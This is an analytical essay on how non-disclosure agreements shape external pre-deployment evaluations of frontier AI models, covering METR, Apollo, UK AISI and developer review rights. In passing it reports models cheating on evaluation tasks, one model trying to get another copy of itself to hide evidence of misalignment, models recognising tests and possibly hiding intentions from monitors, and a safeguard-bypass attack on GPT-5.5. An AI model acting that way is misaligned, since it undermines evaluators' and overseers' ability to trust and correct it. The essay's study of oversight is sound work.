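# Non-disclosure agreements and the unseen share of external evaluations of frontier AI models

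## External testing before release and why it is confidential

In an external pre-deployment evaluation, an organisation outside the developer tests an AI model before the public can use it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a handful of other companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Testers look mainly for severe dangers. They might check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, can break into a computer network or deceives its testers, and how long it can work without supervision.

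Developers mostly arrange this testing by choice. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described safety testing as dependent on companies working voluntarily with third parties. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) pointed out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer can therefore refuse an evaluation if it dislikes the evaluator's terms. This gives developers more power than evaluators to set the terms, which commonly include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids one or both sides from revealing whatever it defines as confidential.

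### The main evaluators

Four private organisations come up most often here. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a good deal of free access to their models. Apollo Research, which became a public benefit corporation in 2026, is best known for tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. SecureBio works on biological risk and has a widely used test of virology knowledge. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools to examine how models behave.

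Two government bodies do similar work. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested models since it began in November 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow tests in classified settings.

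OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes some of what external evaluators find. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when told, in effect, that high scores might block its deployment. It did not, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got past the same model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied.

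### How an evaluation runs

An engagement is one evaluator's work on one model under one agreement. It typically begins with a request from the developer, which also decides how much work to ask for. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, says its members seek outside assessment at the times and depths that seem most likely to yield useful information. Developers don't always request a full set of tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes reviews of the company's methods, and sessions in which subject experts try a model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. OpenAI asked for a methods review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few organisations outside the big companies could have repeated the experiments.

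After signing the NDA, the evaluator gets access to the model but rarely receives its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The model normally stays on the developer's computers, and the evaluator sends it prompts through a programming interface (API), much as a paying customer would. The evaluator often tests a checkpoint, a version saved during training, because the final model does not exist yet. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that the assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint carries over to the released model only if later training changed little.

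Evaluators also want versions without safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain detailed information about them, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, UK AISI asked for a "helpful only" version, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to switch off other safeguards, train the model further on chosen examples, and talk regularly with the developer's technical staff.

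Evaluators then test the model, often in a hurry. UK AISI planned for three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out what the model can do. In the most serious cases, experts spend several weeks attacking the model, sometimes with trials that measure how much it helps human users. To save time, the institute writes its methods and a draft of its report before it gets the model.

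External evaluators first share their results privately with the developer, ideally while it can still act on them. The public learns about them later, if at all. The developer may summarise the findings in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The evaluator may publish its own report, usually after the developer has read the draft.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR, 2026), followed this course. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without guardrails), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting it up for tests, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11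 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither number. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the post before METR published it.

### What each side has to protect

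The GPT-5.6 Sol case also shows that evaluators accept confidentiality because developers would share less without it. METR says it is valuable that companies can share technical details in confidence, and thinks it reasonable for them to check drafts for accidental leaks.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem that arises when an evaluator needs to know something the developer wants to keep from it. The problem is mutual when the developer also needs to know something the evaluator wants to keep secret. An NDA addresses the developer's half of the problem by letting the evaluator learn a secret while forbidding the evaluator to share it.

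A developer's obvious secrets are its model weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and the methods behind them. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better model architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a competitor who learned them would save a great deal of money. Even an innocent-looking request can expose such secrets. Evaluators like to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word because these allow more precise statistics, but they can also reveal internal dimensions of the model. Details of safeguards are sensitive too, since they help people trying to bypass them. Some of the motives on the paper's list deserve less sympathy. A developer may keep its training data secret to defend itself against copyright claims, or obscure which version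 an evaluator tested so that it can release a different one.

Confidentiality also protects release plans. An evaluator that starts work knows that a model exists and can guess when it will launch, which is worth money to rivals and investors. But a launch date is public on launch day, whereas details of an architecture may stay valuable for years. Protecting release plans therefore cannot explain continued silence about a test once the model is on sale.

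Evaluators also have to protect their questions. If the questions end up in training data, the next model's score may reflect memory rather than ability, and a developer can in principle record every prompt sent through its own API. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one. Evaluators may also need to keep their methods confidential. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and behaved differently during it. A contract can forbid a developer to log or reuse test questions, and OpenAI offers some evaluators an arrangement in which it retains no data, but evaluators cannot easily verify that a developer keeps such a promise.

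Evaluators who keep their methods from the developer may find less. After an outside test of one of its models in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues respond that deeper access would bring most of the same benefit while preserving more of the evaluator's independence.

Evaluations are kept confidential for security reasons as well as commercial ones. Test material on weapons or hacking can be dangerous, and so can a working method for removing a model's safeguards. UK AISI holds both kinds of information and handles them under government security rules. The danger is a good reason to withhold questions, transcripts and attack methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold the overall verdict, which seldom helps anyone do harm.

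### What an agreement can hide

Confidentiality can cover the fact that an evaluation took place, its findings, and the terms on which the evaluator did it. The public may know any one of these without the others.

Even the existence of an evaluation can be confidential. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, what it can do and when the tests will happen. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Staff also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because outsiders could then take a refusal to comment on another model as a sign that METR does have access. UK AISI has used one set of codenames for companies and another for individual tests. If a developer never releases a model, there may never be an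 occasion to announce its evaluation. NIST has stated that CAISI evaluated state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, but did not name them.

More often, the public knows that a test happened but sees only part of the result. A system card may summarize weeks of work in a few sentences. An evaluator's own report can be much fuller but still leave out whatever depended on information from the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could freely publish only the parts based on facts already public and needed OpenAI's approval for the rest.

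The terms of an external evaluation are the easiest part to overlook. They include which checkpoint the evaluator had, for how long, whether it had safeguards, what the evaluator was paid, and who approved the text. A finding of no dangerous capability is weaker evidence after three days with an early checkpoint than after a month with the final model. Yet an agreement may make its own terms confidential, as in contract excerpts that OpenAI has published.

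### From the first tests to regular practice

Some terms of the best-known early testing arrangement became public, which is unusual. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and founded the group that is now METR. TIME reported that she left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. The group began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its old homepage listed Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. In the first half of 2023, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release.

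*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post from the first half of 2024, describes METR's past work with AI companies as informal pilots or research collaborations, though many people had taken it for an audit. All of the work was done under NDA. METR had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and it lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI had already acknowledged the limited access in GPT-4's system card. ARC had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them, and it never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

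In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* disputed a common belief in AI safety that METR routinely saw models before release. Stein-Perlman found no sign that METR had received special access since the 2023 tests. In public information, Stein-Perlman found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, when Google DeepMind gave UK AISI minimal access. However, public information would look the same if developers were using evaluators and keeping it confidential. Stein-Perlman also missed outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had publicly described in a technical report, and later added it to the post.

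The post no longer describes current practice. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, followed by eleven reports done in partnership with developers up to September 2026, though it does not show which of these tests came before release. Apollo reports that it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Around the end of that year, it told prospective engineers in a job advertisement, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, to expect a new round of testing every couple of weeks.

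## What the agreements let a developer withhold

Few of the contracts for this testing are public. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from three excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 and from METR's notes on the terms of its work for OpenAI and Anthropic. These sources cover what counts as confidential, how an evaluator may use it, who approves publication and how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. For other clauses common in NDAs, such as review deadlines and penalties, the best guide is general legal practice.

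OpenAI calls its excerpts illustrative. They seem to come from at least two standard contracts, because two of them use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator and the third uses "Researcher". The Researcher contract is more permissive, and its exceptions may not apply to an evaluator who signed the Supplier contract.

### What counts as confidential

Like an ordinary NDA, the Supplier contract covers anything the evaluator learns on the job about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research. But it also covers its own terms and the evaluator's work product, which would normally include test scores, transcripts and the report. One phrase refers to OpenAI licensing this work back to the evaluator, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns it.

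Any output of a "non-public model" is also confidential. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the day the evaluator proposes to publish. If an evaluator tests a model in July and OpenAI launches it in August, the model no longer counts as non-public in September. However, the definition includes "versions and snapshots", so results from a checkpoint or a version without safeguards that OpenAI never released stay confidential however long the evaluator waits. These include some of the most useful results.

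The contract has the usual exceptions for information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that someone else was free to pass on. An evaluator's existing test questions should therefore remain its own. The Researcher contract adds an exception for facts that people without access to OpenAI's secrets worked out independently.

### Using and sharing what the evaluator learns

Under the Supplier contract, the evaluator may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI. This is stricter than a ban on disclosure, since people can profit from the information without telling anyone, for example by betting on it. METR warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside information.

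METR also asks staff to avoid sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as saying that no developer has anything close to a given capability. Such a remark doesn't mention a secret, but listeners can infer more from it when the speaker has seen unreleased models. These are METR's own rules rather than contract terms, but they give an idea of how much a duty of confidence can limit what evaluators say publicly.

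Confidentiality can also keep evaluators from sharing findings with each other. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR permission to talk with Apollo about what Apollo had seen in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. Those observations were relevant to the argument METR was reviewing, that Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Without such permission, two evaluators who had each noticed part of a problem might never combine their findings. Even inside METR, only a small team could see Anthropic's draft report at first.

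### Naming the developer

Commercial contracts often forbid each side from using the other's name publicly without consent. OpenAI's excerpts contain no such clause. "Any information" about OpenAI and its business, read broadly, might include the fact that it had hired an evaluator, but this is unclear from the excerpts.

Better evidence comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In it, METR mentions that Anthropic allowed it to say publicly throughout the review that the work was under way. METR would have had little reason to mention this if evaluators could always disclose their ongoing reviews. The permission is valuable because it makes a suppressed report easier to notice: if METR announces a review and nothing appears, people can ask why.

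### Review, approval and delay

Before an evaluator publishes, the developer usually reads the draft. In a confidentiality review, the developer checks for confidential information but doesn't try to change the conclusions. With an approval right, it can legally stop publication of all or part of the report. If the developer and evaluator agree on the changes, the two arrangements can look identical from outside, because in both cases the developer reads a draft, asks for changes and the report comes out.

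Under the Supplier contract, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research and publication if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. An evaluator therefore needs approval even for a draft that contains no confidential information, and the excerpt does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. The Researcher contract is looser because its duty of confidence does not apply to published research results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

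OpenAI describes its own review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is hard to judge here because the estimates depend on choices of method. METR's two estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed widely because METR treated cheating differently in each. When it excluded the cheating attempts altogether, it got a third estimate, 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. A developer who disliked one of these choices could present its objection as a factual correction. OpenAI evidently did not insist on such a correction, as METR published all three estimates.

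In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's reviews and had a general veto over their publication. METR said the veto existed because the arrangement was still a pilot, and said it aimed to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

The power to delay publication can have much the same effect as the power to refuse it, since a warning about a model is most useful before the model launches. Contracts for company-sponsored university research commonly give the sponsor a month or two to read a manuscript, after which the researchers may publish. OpenAI's excerpts set no such deadline. In practice the reviews have been quick. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, on November 14, 2025 and published the final one five days later. Anthropic received METR's updated review of the Opus 4.6 report on March 4, 2026, and METR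 published it on March 12.

### Redaction

Redaction can range from cutting a number to removing the main evidence for a conclusion. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR took out of its GPT-5 report: details and exact wording of the assurances it had requested from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on August 1, 2025. Sato said that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

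In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one passage to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training since Opus 4.5. The published version still includes METR's judgement that the changes may have been large enough to make the older model's good behaviour weak evidence about the newer one, but it doesn't describe the changes. METR said the missing details were not essential to any of its major conclusions.

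An evaluator bound by an NDA can also check whether a developer's redactions are fair. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report but let METR read them. METR thought that publishing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also noticed that Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

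The right to say that material was redacted is a separate term, and METR had it for the Anthropic reviews. If an evaluator lacks this right, readers may mistake a redacted section for a complete one. METR now attaches redaction statements to some of its work, including its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Duration and remedies

Under the Researcher contract, the duty of confidence ends two years after the disclosure, except for trade secrets, which remain confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. If the two-year limit applied to something OpenAI told an evaluator in August 2025, the evaluator could reveal it in August 2027. By then the information may be less useful to people deciding whether to use the model.

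The trade secret exception could last much longer. American law defines a trade secret, roughly, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method can easily meet that definition for many years, but it is less clear that a finding such as "this model deceived its testers" would. The Supplier excerpts contain no time limit, though the full contract may have one.

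The excerpts also do not include remedies for a breach. NDAs in general often allow the injured side to seek damages and a court order against further disclosure, and require the other side to return or destroy confidential material. The Researcher contract does permit disclosures that the law requires. But a developer can usually punish an evaluator it no longer trusts without going to court, by declining to share the next model. This would immediately harm an organisation whose work depends on early access.

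### METR's notes on independence

METR included a "note on independence" in its GPT-5 report in August 2025 and used almost the same wording for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR did each evaluation under what it calls a standard NDA. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

According to a footnote, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. This does not rule out changes that METR thought harmless, such as the cuts Sato listed for GPT-5.

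According to the footnote, OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" or as accountability the public can rely on. METR still calls the arrangement an excellent step forward, because it lets the two sides work out, without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship, how third-party evaluation should run.

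OpenAI's legal right would matter even if it never used it, because the contract binds the company, while an informal understanding depends on the people who reached it. If an evaluator found something alarming a week before a major launch, the final decision about publication might fall to executives who had no part in the understanding and who have far more to lose than when the evaluation began. The evaluator could remind them of what their colleagues had said, but would be in a weak position to publish against their wishes. Commercial contracts also commonly state that the written text replaces any earlier understanding.

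The right to approve a report can influence it before anyone reads the draft. An evaluator who knows that a company's lawyers must approve the text may choose milder words or leave out a claim that seems likely to start a long argument. METR's statement about the review covers only what happened after OpenAI saw the draft, so it doesn't show how METR would have written the report with an unconditional right to publish. There is no evidence that METR held back, but this kind of influence is hard to detect, even for the people subject to it.

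Readers also cannot confirm that a developer has never used its right to block a report. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations and blocks one report. The other nine reports could each truthfully state that the developer's review changed none of their conclusions. If the tenth evaluation was secret from the start, the public would see no sign that a report had been blocked.

The best evidence that developers tolerate criticism is another of the Anthropic reviews, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50%", which is far from ruling it out.

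METR learned from private correspondence that one employee had never directly answered the central question. It wrote that Anthropic was therefore inaccurate in reporting that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted this detail, but did neither.

This matters a good deal, but METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without serious trouble. None of the METR reviews discussed here found that a model was too dangerous to use. A developer would be much more tempted to withhold a report that did.

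### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI presents NDAs as a way to share more with evaluators. By default it offers models and information that it intends to make public or that are ready for production. If a safety question requires more, it may supply, under strict security, unreleased information or a model that answers harmful requests. It says it tries to let evaluators publish without revealing confidential information. Its examples of work published after its review are METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo's report on o1, and an assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular, an AI security company.

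Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons: some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators can study this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

The industry's common position, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), is more cautious. The paper recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors honour confidentiality agreements and prove that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. The Forum accepts that an outsider may be unable to repeat a developer's tests if disclosing the methods would expose company secrets.

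The Forum wants assessments to report their results comprehensively and to be independent in judgement, but it says that rules for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information still need work. It therefore leaves open whether a developer may block publication of a conclusion that reveals no proprietary information.

The need to catch accidental leaks, which METR accepts, supports a confidentiality review and limited redactions, but not a veto over a whole report, since a developer can protect a secret by removing the sentence that contains it. The strongest defence of the veto is that external evaluation is voluntary, and a nervous developer may agree to a first pilot only if it can block the report. Secrets and conclusions also cannot be cleanly separated. If METR writes that a new model's training is worryingly different from its predecessor's, it tells competitors something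 about the training.

### More access, less freedom to publish

An evaluator that refuses all confidential information can publish whatever it likes. METR did something close to this when it evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, so neither developer had to approve the results. But METR could not see what the developers knew about their models or warn anyone before release.

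Non-public information can greatly improve an evaluation. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic how far training had pushed Opus 4 to make its written reasoning look acceptable. A model under such pressure may learn to hide bad intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator with only public access could not have prompted the correction this way. Yet METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its original list of questions.

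The same exchange made METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stronger but harder to check. METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do by April 2026. Its worst-case projection was a time horizon of about 13 and a half hours, and it thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20. For the calculation, METR assumed that OpenAI might use a model internally for 60 days before releasing it. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit.

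In its public table of OpenAI's assurances, METR states only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to the assumptions on this point. The forecast is better supported as a result, but readers can't check that support. They can still inspect the 60-day guess, because METR chose it before receiving the confidential information.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was free to publish only what was based on public information. The table applies that rule to what OpenAI supplied. The last column is an inference from METR's description, and the contract may set different limits.

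| What METR received | What it can help an evaluator judge | Free to publish after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| The final checkpoint | How well the released model performs | Probably, if the public has the same version |
| The "railfree" version | What the model can do when safeguards don't get in the way | No, unless OpenAI makes the results public |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model plans to cheat or suspects a test | No, unless OpenAI makes the reasoning public |
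| OpenAI's benchmark scores | Whether METR's own results are misleading | Only the scores that OpenAI has published |
| Reports of internal incidents | How the model misbehaves in real work, and whether OpenAI notices | Only the incidents that OpenAI has published |
| Answers about risk | Whether METR's assumptions about the model are sound | Only the answers that OpenAI has published |

The first row contains the results that METR could most easily publish. But cheating had made METR's main measurement unreliable, so it relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores. It also used incidents OpenAI had reported, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

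METR found these incidents somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour and told an outsider about it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these problems, it would probably detect worse ones too. Without the incident reports, METR would have had much less basis for judging OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing any part of that judgement that relied on unpublished incidents.

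If a conclusion depends on even one confidential fact, the developer can gain control over the whole conclusion. Evaluators can limit this by reaching a separate verdict from public evidence alone, though this works less well if that evidence is too thin to support one. In its reviews for Anthropic, METR lists public and non-public evidence separately and tries to mark where non-public evidence informed its views.

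METR expects that problem to grow. If future models seem better behaved, it may be because they have learned to evade monitoring, and METR says ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI began offering more of that access in the autumn of 2026.

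## What the public record shows and what it misses

Outsiders usually learn about an engagement from the developer's system card. Evaluators also publish their own reports, and some results appear later in papers that combine many tests. Governments announce totals, developers answer surveys, and insiders occasionally talk to journalists. Some engagements may not appear in any of these sources.

### System cards

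*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders were assessing frontier AI at the end of 2025. The paper has nearly fifty authors, some of whom work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, and they relied on their own experience where they had no published source. They probably know more than most people about evaluations done in confidence, but some of them work for organisations that could gain from the wider auditing the paper recommends.

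Brundage and colleagues found public reporting sparse and inconsistent. Some system cards named the evaluators, but others mentioned outside testing only in general terms, and many didn't explain how the tests worked. If a card doesn't name the evaluator, readers can't ask it for details and other developers can't hire it. The researchers accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, but they don't think this comes close to explaining all of the missing detail.

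Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google paid civil society groups and companies to test Gemini 2.5 Pro for risks involving autonomy, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and harms to society. The testers chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's experts then reviewed the model's answers, rated how harmful they were and wrote the reports. Readers get Google's judgement of the testers' evidence and can't tell whether any of the testers would have given a worse rating. Brundage and colleagues point out that it is usually unclear whether such testers are allowed to discuss their work.

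A system card that names its evaluators may still give mostly the developer's version of their findings. For GPT-5, OpenAI summarised the evaluators' findings, asked them to check the facts and published excerpts that both sides had agreed on, but had the final say over the card. Anthropic wrote its own summary of what UK AISI and Apollo had found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator that thinks a summary is too mild can say so publicly only in its own report, if the NDA allows one.

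There is also normally no system card for a model that a developer tests and then drops. If the developer never announced the model, the public record doesn't show that it existed. An announced model can leave public evidence even if it isn't released. In April 2026 Anthropic was still keeping its Mythos model from the general public, but people knew that it existed and that UK AISI had access to it, so Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) could compare its hacking ability with GPT-5.5's.

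### Evaluators' own reports

OpenAI named nine outside testers for GPT-5. It gave examples of published evaluator reports on the model from only two of them, METR and Irregular. The other seven may also have published something, but readers can't tell from a developer's list of evaluators how many reports are public.

Reports can also arrive late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but METR's report is from August. Anthropic launched the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and METR's report followed at the end of October. Anyone who counted METR's partnerships in mid-2024 would have missed both. A late report also leaves it unclear whether the evaluator had the model before release. By contrast, METR published its findings on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI launched each model, so it must have tested them beforehand.

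Some evaluations never reach a report because the work stops. The developer may cancel the model, or the evaluator may run out of time and move on to the next one. A partial example became public in April 2026. UK AISI had found an attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said that its external red-teaming campaigns, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious hacking attack. But Transformer pointed out that UK AISI could not properly test that version.

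The public knows about this unfinished check because the institute's original finding and its inability to verify the fix were both public. Under a stricter agreement, people might have seen only OpenAI's assurance. That assurance rested partly on outside testing, and to judge how much the testing adds, readers would need to know who did it and on what terms.

Other findings reach the developer in full but are not published. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their first results so that it could try to reproduce them and compare them with its own. This is a sensible way to improve a model before launch, but summaries written for engineers need not be published. Consultancies may add to this private work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a full-service evaluation practice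 that Anthropic set up with Accenture, and warns that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of such evaluations.

Results that had no report of their own can still appear in research papers. Evaluators often prefer to wait until they have several models to compare, since a trend is more interesting than a single score. But a paper may pool the results or remove the models' names, in which case readers learn that testing happened but can't match it to a particular engagement.

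### Surveys and the press

Surveys can reveal testing that developers have not otherwise announced. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry. The institute cites only its survey for both statements. If the two companies had not replied, the institute would presumably have marked them "Not Mentioned", as it did Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

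Specialists can miss this kind of evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before deployment. Yet in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had published a survey answer in which Z.ai said that, before its own staff used the model widely, outsiders tested it for scheming, hacking ability and awareness of being tested. Brundage and colleagues may have overlooked this answer or decided that a survey answer was not enough evidence.

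Journalists can report on an evaluation without the developer's permission, but their sources often need it to talk. If an evaluator's employee describes a confidential test to a reporter, the employee breaks the contract and the evaluator may lose access to the next model. Leaks are therefore more likely when someone is angry or alarmed. Routine tests that went well are unlikely to make the news, so they may be the least visible.

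### How METR keeps an evaluation secret

Evaluators work hard to prevent leaks. METR gave the fullest public account of its precautions in February 2026. Its policy sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. The policy covers unreleased models as well as METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. More of the staff can see METR's test tasks and methods, and METR eventually publishes much of this work.

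METR staff put the level at the start of the names of documents and Slack channels, so nobody has to remember it. They can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. METR also centrally controls who can join each channel.

METR also separates sensitive projects from one another. Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it prompts or read its answers. METR's testing agents are public, and its core team can see the code that analyses results, but the researchers make a secret copy of both for each evaluation. Otherwise, a colleague reading the shared code might notice changes made for a particular model and guess what was going on.

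The animal codenames extend to the developer. Staff say "playful-panda lab" instead of the company's name, even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. A habit is easier to keep if it has no exceptions, and someone else may be listening. METR's list of easy mistakes includes holding sensitive discussions in poorly soundproofed rooms and giving calendar events revealing names, which then appear on the displays outside meeting rooms.

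New METR employees get individual training in which a colleague poses as a curious outsider and asks them awkward questions. The policy gives them standard replies. Staff report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and METR logs slips and near misses to work out what went wrong.

METR's *Updates* page reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and attackers later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained either time.

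Because of these precautions, few people at METR could say how many unreleased models it is testing. An employee outside a project may know that "playful-panda" exists but not which company made it or whether the company has since released it under another name, so even a total leaked by an insider might be wrong.

### Why METR can't correct a wrong count

METR's list of mistakes also includes confirming that it doesn't have access to a model, which "reveals information by exclusion". Suppose five developers each have an unreleased model, METR is testing two of them, and a journalist asks about all five. If METR truthfully denies having access to three and says nothing about the other two, the journalist can work out which two it is testing. Staff therefore have to leave false rumours about METR's access uncorrected.

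A published count creates the same difficulty. If an article said that METR had tested four models before release this year when the true number was six, a correction would reveal two secret engagements, and people who follow the industry could probably guess which companies were close to a launch. If the true number were three, a correction would reveal no secret test. But if METR then stayed silent when a later article's count was too low, readers might think it had accepted that figure.

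METR can discuss an evaluation publicly once the developer gives permission, as Anthropic did when it let METR announce a review that was still under way. Developers could also correct the public count of evaluations themselves, since the secrecy mostly benefits them, but they have little reason to do so unless the wrong figure embarrasses them.

Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 AI Lab Watch post left out the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Stein-Perlman could add it because Google had described it publicly. If the post had missed a secret test, the omission would have been harder to correct, because everyone who knew about the test would probably have been under an NDA.

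### What counts as one evaluation

Published totals differ in whether they count models, reports, findings or individual tests. The unit here is the engagement. UK AISI and CAISI testing the same model counts as two engagements, while one evaluator testing three checkpoints of that model counts as one. A researcher who tests a released model as an ordinary customer needs no special agreement, so that work is not counted.

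The number of METR evaluations depends on whether one counts reports or engagements. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced three of them, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the companies' involvement, and the other 12 in partnership with developers. Three of the 12 cover two models each: GPT-4 and Claude; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1; and o3 and o4-mini. By the definition used here, the 12 reports represent 15 engagements.

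That list also leaves out much of METR's work with developers. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some of this work concerns a single model, but much of it examines how a company operates. This work should be counted separately because a single risk report or monitoring system can cover several models.

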